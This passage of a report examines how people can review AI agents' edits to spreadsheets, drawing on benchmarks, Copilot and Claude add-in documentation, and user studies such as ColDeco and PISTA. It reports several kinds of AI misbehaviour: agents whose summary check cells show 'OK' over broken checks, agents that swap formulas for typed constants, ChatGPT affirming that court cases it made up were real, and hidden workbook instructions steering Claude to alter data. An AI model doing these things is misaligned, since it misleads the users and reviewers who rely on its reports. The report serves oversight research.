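
OpenAI's Codex made every requested change in the easy tasks, but it failed eight of them, all in Excel, because a previously hidden worksheet named Lists was visible in the file it returned. This difference may be harmless, but a list of changed cells would not include it.

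The medium tasks are the most relevant to the owner's question. Codex made all the required changes in 49 of them, but five of those results (10%) failed because of something else in the files. WorkBuddy made all the required changes in 45, and eight of those (18%) failed for the same reason. These figures include presentations and documents, so the rate for workbooks alone could be higher or lower. Still, an edit can apparently do everything the user asked and also contain a change worth finding.

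One WorkBuddy result had almost the same fault as D4. All its current values were correct, but one did not update when the source data changed. The tester reported that the agent had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant.

On the hard tasks, 71% to 88% of the results that the products delivered failed checks on spreadsheet content that should have stayed the same. A check can fail even when the agent damaged nothing. Wu and Wu found a case in which Codex put the exact approved figure into a chart, but the checker rejected it because the reference answer was rounded. Nobody has yet compared the checker's decisions with those of human reviewers.

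Partial scores can hide unwanted changes. Wu and Wu took correct solutions to the 50 easy tasks and made one unrelated change to each. Their checker marked all 50 as failures, but the average partial score was still 90 out of 100.

*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes tasks that test for careless edits. In one task, the agent must add a drop-down list to D2:D29 without affecting column E. In another, the workbook the agent should edit is open behind a different one, which must stay unchanged. If the agent edited the wrong workbook instead, a comparison of the intended workbook before and after the edit would show no changes.

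### Financial models built from scratch

The newest results for financial models come from *MBABench-2.0*, published in October 2026. In each of its 101 tasks, an agent receives instructions and data and builds the whole financial model itself. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure damage to existing formulas, but it shows what kinds of mistakes recent AI models make.

To pass, a workbook must have the correct answer to every question and break only a few of the other rules, such as those on readable formulas and error checks. A typed answer counts as wrong even if the number is right, because nobody can tell whether the workbook calculated it or the agent copied it from another program. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

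The finance experts and researchers behind the benchmark traced each workbook with wrong answers to a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Compared profit figures that covered different items |
| Technical failure | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
| Faulty construction | 11% | Included 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
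| No check for plausibility | 2% | Let a product's share of customers exceed 100% |

For the Claude and GPT agents, the first two causes account for 85% of the workbooks with wrong answers. As agents improve, a larger share of their errors is therefore in formulas that work as the agent intended but calculate the wrong thing. A comparison can display such a formula, but a reviewer can't recognize the error without knowing what the request meant.

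Correct answers don't guarantee a reusable spreadsheet model. In one task requiring a daily forecast over ten years, only Claude Fable 5.1 answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed because it had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year period, so the spreadsheet broke when important inputs changed substantially.

The agents' own error checks can also mislead a reviewer. Nearly every agent added a sheet of checks with one cell that summarised them as "OK" or "FAIL". In dozens of workbooks, this cell could show "OK" when some checks were broken. In one workbook by Grok 4.6, the summary counted only cells containing the word "FAIL", so it skipped any check that returned an error code such as #VALUE!.

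### Copilot in Excel

Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes three modes. In edit mode, the default, Copilot changes the open workbook directly. In plan mode, it first writes a plan, which the user reviews and confirms. In chat mode, it answers questions without changing anything.

In the example, if a plan listed a new row and a revenue formula but no change to the total, the owner might notice the omission before the edit began. The plan would help with the fault in D4 only if it also listed the replacement of that formula.

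While Copilot works in edit mode, the user can read its reasoning in a side pane, watch the cells change and press a Stop button. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Added These New Features to Excel in April 2026* (2026), Copilot also highlights the areas it has modified. The article doesn't mention whether the highlighting shows the old formula, which the owner would need to judge the change to D4. The total in D7 might not be highlighted, since the agent never edited it.

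In an earlier version of its guidance, Microsoft told users to be careful with sensitive or shared files because Copilot changes them directly. Microsoft also said that editing works only when Excel is set to calculate automatically. Values that depend on the edited cells should therefore be current when the edit ends, but the user has to know which ones to check.

After an edit, the user can ask Copilot which changes it made. Microsoft lists this among its sample questions about the change history, which suggests that the history separates Copilot's edits from those made by people.

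Users can reverse an edit with Excel's undo command or return to an earlier version. Undo starts with the most recent change, so reversing an early mistake can also remove later work that was correct. Microsoft's introduction to Copilot does not mention a view of old and new formulas or a way to accept some changes and reject others. A user who wants to reverse only one change can correct the cell by hand, but has to know what it contained before the edit.

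### Claude for Excel

Claude for Excel is an add-in that opens in a pane beside the workbook. According to Anthropic's guide, its answers include citations that users can click to go to the cited cells. An owner who asked how the total was calculated could follow the citations to D2:D5 and see that the range stopped above the new product, but an owner who thought the total was right would have no reason to ask.

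Claude warns users before it overwrites existing data. This is the documented feature most likely to help with D4, where the agent replaced a formula. The guide does not explain whether the warning shows the old formula or treats a formula differently from an ordinary number. The warning would not appear for D7, because the agent's mistake was to leave the cell alone.

Claude also asks for confirmation before risky operations. A workbook from an outside source may contain hidden instructions to the AI. Anthropic found in tests that such instructions could, in some cases, make Claude change important data if it acted without verification. Anthropic therefore advises people to use the add-in only with workbooks they trust and to read each confirmation carefully.

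For downstream values, the guide suggests asking Claude, for example, to raise a growth rate from 5% to 10% and show the effect on a company's estimated value. Such a request could expose a number typed in place of a formula if the user changed the right input, such as the price in C4 in the example.

Anthropic does not recommend using Claude for Excel for audit-critical calculations unless someone verifies them, or for final client work without human review. It advises users to review all changes and to start from a trusted copy of the workbook when asking for extensive edits. Keeping a second, untouched copy would also let them check the edited workbook against the earlier version in a comparison tool.

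A colleague who reviews the workbook later may not have the conversation that explains the edit. Claude for Excel stores its chat history in the user's browser and doesn't transfer it to other devices. The add-in also leaves no record in the audit logs Anthropic provides to large organisations, although organisations that have turned on a separate compliance service can retrieve the sessions through it.

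The table compares what the two companies' guides and the report on highlighting describe. Other features may exist, and those described may not help users notice errors.

| What a reviewer needs | Copilot in Excel | Claude for Excel |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before an edit | A plan to confirm, in Plan mode | Warnings about overwriting and risky operations |
| Location of changed cells | Highlighting | Citations in answers |
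| Old and new formulas together | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Ranges that a formula uses | No special display mentioned | Explanations and citations on request |
| Downstream values | Recalculated in the workbook | Recalculated, and described on request |
| Missed updates | No special check mentioned | No special check mentioned |
| Rejecting single changes | Not mentioned | Only risky operations, before they run |

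### ChatGPT for Excel and Gemini in Sheets

OpenAI's add-in, ChatGPT for Excel, also changes the open workbook directly, according to MBABench-2.0. That benchmark and SpreadsheetBench 2 both tested the add-in, but they graded the finished workbooks, not what users could see or reject during editing. The results therefore don't show whether a user would see an old formula beside the new one, the range it covers, or a warning about a missed update.

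MBABench-2.0 found that the Excel add-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic produced workbooks that were harder to check than those the same models built through the companies' own apps. The add-ins more often left out sources for assumptions, names for important inputs and notes explaining formulas. Without such notes, a reviewer has to work out each formula's purpose from its cell references alone.

Edits by both add-ins may also appear in Show Changes, but a copy of the workbook saved beforehand is a safer record of the old formulas.

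Google's 70.48% score for Gemini in Sheets likewise measures finished edits, not how well people can review them. People can check Gemini's work in the Google Sheets version history, but the default view hides rows without changes, so they need to open the full worksheet to see those rows.

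## User studies of people checking AI spreadsheet work

Several research groups have watched people use different kinds of help to decide whether to accept a workbook that an AI agent has returned. Participants usually liked tools that showed more of the AI's work, but in most of the studies these tools made little measurable difference to the results.

### Co-audit and ColDeco

In May 2023, researchers at Microsoft held a workshop on how people could check what generative AI produces. In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) use "co-audit" to mean any such checking that people do with the help of a tool. They describe work with an AI system as a cycle of prompt, response and audit. At the end of a cycle, the user may accept the response, find a mistake in it, or realise that the request was wrong.

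Someone who checks a colleague's work knows roughly what the colleague was trying to do and which mistakes people tend to make. Gordon and colleagues point out that AI output follows different patterns, so this experience is less useful. They recommend directing users to the most likely errors and using existing tools for checking people's work, which would include programs that compare workbooks.

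They also advise against relying on a language model to check itself. Their example is a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT answered yes, but it had made the cases up, and a judge fined the lawyer. The owner of the example workbook would take a similar risk by asking the agent whether its edit was correct.

Several of the same researchers built ColDeco, an Excel add-in for checking columns that an AI model has calculated. Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *COLDECO*, give the example of a user who asks for a column of people's initials. An early code-writing model from OpenAI writes a short program that fills the column, and ColDeco helps the user check it in three ways:

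- It describes the calculation in words, using fixed templates to translate the program.
- It adds helper columns with intermediate results, such as the first letter of each middle name.
- It displays summary rows, each standing for all the rows that the program treats alike.

To choose the summary rows, ColDeco labels every value in a row, including intermediate results, by features such as whether it is missing, empty or positive. It groups rows with identical labels and displays one row from each group, with the group's size. In the example, one group contains nine people who have a middle name and correct initials, and the other contains two people who have no middle name and get an empty cell. A user who looked only at the top of the table would not have seen the empty cells.

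Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 people to judge four AI-calculated columns each. Two columns were correct and two were wrong in a few rows. Participants had seven minutes per column and had helper columns for only two of the four. All had experience with spreadsheet formulas, and most were also fairly experienced programmers.

Participants judged the correct columns accurately in 43 of 48 attempts, but the faulty ones in only 20 of 48. In the other attempts on faulty columns, they answered wrongly 12 times and ran out of time 16 times. Ferdowsi and colleagues blame the time limit and tentatively conclude that people could diagnose such columns without it. But of the 32 attempts on faulty columns that people finished, 12 (38%) were wrong. The faulty columns also involved more complicated calculations than the correct ones, which may partly explain the difference in accuracy.

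The helper columns did not improve the results. One faulty column was supposed to mark TV shows that were popular or had high ratings from enough voters. Two of the 12 people with helper columns judged it correctly, compared with seven of the 12 without them, though the study was small enough that this difference could be due to chance. The fault was in the last of the program's chain of conditions, and users had to expand the columns four times to reach it. Participants still rated the usefulness of the values in the helper columns 4.5 out of 5 on average.

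The study had no plain Excel group because the researchers assumed ColDeco would be better than no help. ColDeco also addresses a simpler problem than checking the agent's edit. With ColDeco, one program fills the whole column, so every cell follows the same rule, whereas in the example D4 no longer follows the same rule as the other revenue cells.

### Checking a description

Many people who use AI for calculations read its explanation and never look at the formulas or code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well such people could find flaws. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each reviewed eight AI analyses of a TV company's sales, with the methods and results described in words and the code hidden.

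The conditions favoured careful checking. Virk and Liu made sure the descriptions matched the code. They warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to restate its methods in their own words, and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

Even so, many flaws were each noticed by only one participant, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Participants objected to a described step more often than they noticed a missing one. For instance, most did not object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays matter.

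In a second survey, Virk and Liu gave 18 people descriptions divided into clear steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives that the AI could have chosen. The steps helped most clearly with an analysis that should have searched a range of prices for the best one but tested only one price. Eight of nine people noticed this when the description was in steps, compared with five of ten who read ordinary paragraphs. Only four of nine noticed it when the steps came with alternatives. On half of the tasks, however, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives didn't point to those flaws directly.

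Each group had nine or ten people, so these comparisons are rough. The difficulty with missing steps matters more for spreadsheets, because a total can leave out a row. The researchers corrected the descriptions in this study by hand, so an agent's own summary may be less complete.

### Plans before the edit

A plan gives the user something to check before the workbook changes. In February 2026, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft tested a planning prototype with 24 people (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026). The prototype used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Plan mode now in Microsoft's Copilot grew out of it.

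The prototype first reads the workbook and asks about anything unclear in the request. It then writes a plan of at most seven steps, with one sentence per step and no low-level implementation details. The user can edit the plan directly or through the chat, and can run all of it or only the first few steps. The agent cannot edit the workbook until the user starts the plan.

Each participant did one task with the plan and a similar one with an agent that started editing immediately. Half created a personal budget and a schedule, and the other half used existing data to choose a film and plan a holiday.

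| | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Average number of messages refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Average time in minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Requirements stated after the agent had edited | 14% | 41% |
| Participants very satisfied with the workbook | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

The plan moved much of the conversation earlier. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and these answers contained 44% of the requirements they stated. They made fewer refinements later, but the whole task took slightly longer.

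Kumar and colleagues suggest that planning helped people build workbooks closer to what they wanted. The nearly identical satisfaction ratings give little support to this, and the researchers found no notable difference in the workbooks' contents. They compared the number of worksheets, tables and charts, the kinds of information in the budgets and schedules, and the columns people used to choose a film or holiday. They did not check whether the formulas were correct, so the study provides no evidence on whether planning prevents errors. Fewer refinements could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes, or that people looked for them less.

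Only ten of the 24 participants changed the first version of the plan, two of them by editing it directly, and six ran part of a plan before the rest. Yet 14 spoke favourably about being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such controls can improve the experience even if people don't use them. They also raise the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests. In a 2025 study that Sabouri and colleagues cite, plausible but flawed plans easily misled users.

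None of the tasks involved changing an existing model in which other formulas already depended on the data. The owner's request in the example is also more specific than a request for a personal budget, because it gives the quantity and price of the new product. The nine participants who stated the most requirements at the start tended to enjoy working without a plan more.

### Checking each step

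Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that stops during a task so the user can check its work. Eight people used the early version to calculate orders for a food warehouse. That version already worked in steps and described each one, but its highlighting of changed cells did not show their formulas.

Participants could have selected each cell and read its formula, but this was impractical when a step changed a large range. Five participants hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later steps. All eight wanted suggestions of things to check, which one participant called "unknown unknowns".

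The finished version of PISTA works in the following way:

1. Before it starts, it presents an overview of its plan and an editable list of assumptions, such as how it will treat missing values.
2. It stops after each step that changes data or calculations, or that affects later steps. It combines smaller operations into one step so that the user doesn't have to check each of them.
3. At each stop, it explains what it has done and displays the formula, the range the formula reads and the cells it has filled.
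4. The user can continue, ask a question or correct the step. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA creates a new branch for them and keeps the original one, so that the user can compare the results.

#### The comparison

Twelve graduate students and four people who worked in financial analytics then used both PISTA and a simpler agent. The simpler agent had the same abilities, but it made all its changes at once and gave a summary at the end. The participants did two five-part tasks from SpreadsheetBench, with extra requirements for data cleaning and formulas. One task required looking up prices to calculate the cost of orders, and the other required weighting revenue by probability and removing duplicates.

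| Average per session | PISTA | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in the participant's explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 13 | 28 |

Participants met only about half the requirements with either agent. With PISTA, they found roughly one more issue in every three sessions than with the other agent, but this count includes issues that the tool pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues do not report either difference, in requirements met or issues found, as statistically significant.

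The difference in explanations is clearer. After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the points they covered, such as a procedural step, the reason for a change or a specific formula. Participants covered more points with PISTA, but they had just read an explanation at every stop, so some of the improvement may come from remembering it. With the simpler agent, they talked mostly about where it had gone wrong, which is also useful in a review.

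Participants rated PISTA as more helpful and easier to follow, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Fifteen used branching, the most popular feature. Only six used the display of formulas and ranges, although people in the earlier study had requested this kind of information. A formula display may still help those who open it, but designers can't rely on every user doing so.

#### Trust and thoroughness

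One participant said they trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Another checked the work by hand and trusted it more afterwards. Sabouri and colleagues argue that PISTA's step-by-step approach can help people trust an agent to the right degree. Their results don't establish this, because participants reported more trust in PISTA even though its results were hardly more accurate. To test the claim, researchers would have to check whether people trusted correct steps more than faulty ones.

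*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Sabouri and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which interfaces that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance. People preferred less demanding interfaces, even though they performed worse with them. Favourable ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a display helps people find errors.

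#### Taking part or reviewing afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people's participation as the agent works, not better ways to review its finished work. One participant, for example, noticed a choice about conditional formatting that they would not otherwise have checked, and several said PISTA's list of assumptions had alerted them to problems.

The experiment does not test this conclusion, however, because the simpler agent gave participants only a summary, without showing old and new formulas, listing changed ranges or marking downstream values. The result suggests that people understand an edit better with PISTA than with a summary, but a good change view might help as much as PISTA.

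PISTA also differed from the simpler agent in several ways. Its explanations, formula display and list of assumptions could instead be shown after the edit, and a reviewer could use the list as a checklist for the finished workbook. Even when PISTA stops during an edit, the user is reviewing a step the agent has already carried out. The advantage may come from reviewing smaller changes, and a change view can also divide an edit into smaller parts.

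The study relied on errors the agents happened to make, and they may have made more in one condition than in the other. The number of issues people found therefore doesn't measure the share they caught. A stronger experiment would give three groups the same faulty edit to review, one with a summary, one with a change view and one with step-by-step checking.

People can also fail to notice a missed update when they take part in every step. In Coblenz and colleagues' study, most of the Google Sheets users inserted a new project themselves but left it out of the average, in a scenario where they would share the workbook with a colleague. When they inserted the project, nothing drew their attention to the formula that needed to change.

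### The example edit in five displays

The table shows what the owner of the example workbook could learn about the agent's two faults from each kind of display.

| Display | Typed number in D4 | Short total in D7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | Only if the agent mentions it | Only if it includes the total or its range |
| Highlighted cells | Shows where, but not what was lost | Not highlighted |
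| Plan | Only if the agent planned it | A step for the total may be missing |
| Step-by-step approval | Yes, if the step lists the replacement | No step to approve |
| Changes grouped by formula | Yes, if it lists lost copies | Only if it also shows which formulas use the group |

A typical summary might state that the agent added product 5 and calculated its revenue as 100, which would be true but would reveal neither fault. A program could write a more reliable summary by comparing the two versions of the workbook, much as ColDeco translates the code that ran. This summary would include D4 even if the agent had replaced its formula by accident. If it also showed the total as 510 before and after the edit, the owner could see that the new revenue was missing.

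Highlighting would mark the new product's cells and D4. Because the request concerned only a new product, a highlight in row 4 would look suspicious even to a reader who couldn't see the old formula. If the agent had changed hundreds of cells, one unexpected highlight would be much harder to notice.

A plan like those in Kumar and colleagues' study could describe the whole edit in one or two sentences. It would probably leave out the typed 150 as an implementation detail, and if the replacement was a slip, the agent wouldn't have planned it. A plan is more useful for checking the total, but if it includes updating the total and the agent then fails to do so, an owner who remembers the plan may assume that the total is correct.

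With step-by-step approval, PISTA's rules would require a stop after the change to D4, because it alters a calculation. The owner could then ask why the agent had typed a number and have it restore the formula. The fault would be easier to miss if PISTA combined the change with the new product's revenue in a single step. PISTA would not ask the owner to approve the total, because the agent never edited it. The owner could still catch the omission if the list of assumptions included one about which products the total covers.

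Grouping changes by formula comes closest to what Sabouri and colleagues call a semantic diff. If a lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula once, with its explanation and ranges, instead of 500 highlighted cells. They present this grouping as part of PISTA's approach, but a program could produce the same display from two saved versions after the agent has finished.

This kind of display would be especially helpful when agents fill large areas. *MBABench-2.0* describes workbooks in which Codex, the benchmark's best agent, put thousands of inactive rows or columns of formulas into even small models. A grouped display could reduce these to a few entries. It would help less with the long, nested formulas that agents wrote on harder tasks, since a reviewer would still have to work out what each one does.

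In the example, the display would have one entry for the revenue formula, showing D6 as a new copy and D4 as a lost copy, replaced by 150. The entry would also have to list the formulas that use the revenue cells for the owner to see that the total covers only D2:D5, while the revenue column extends to D6.
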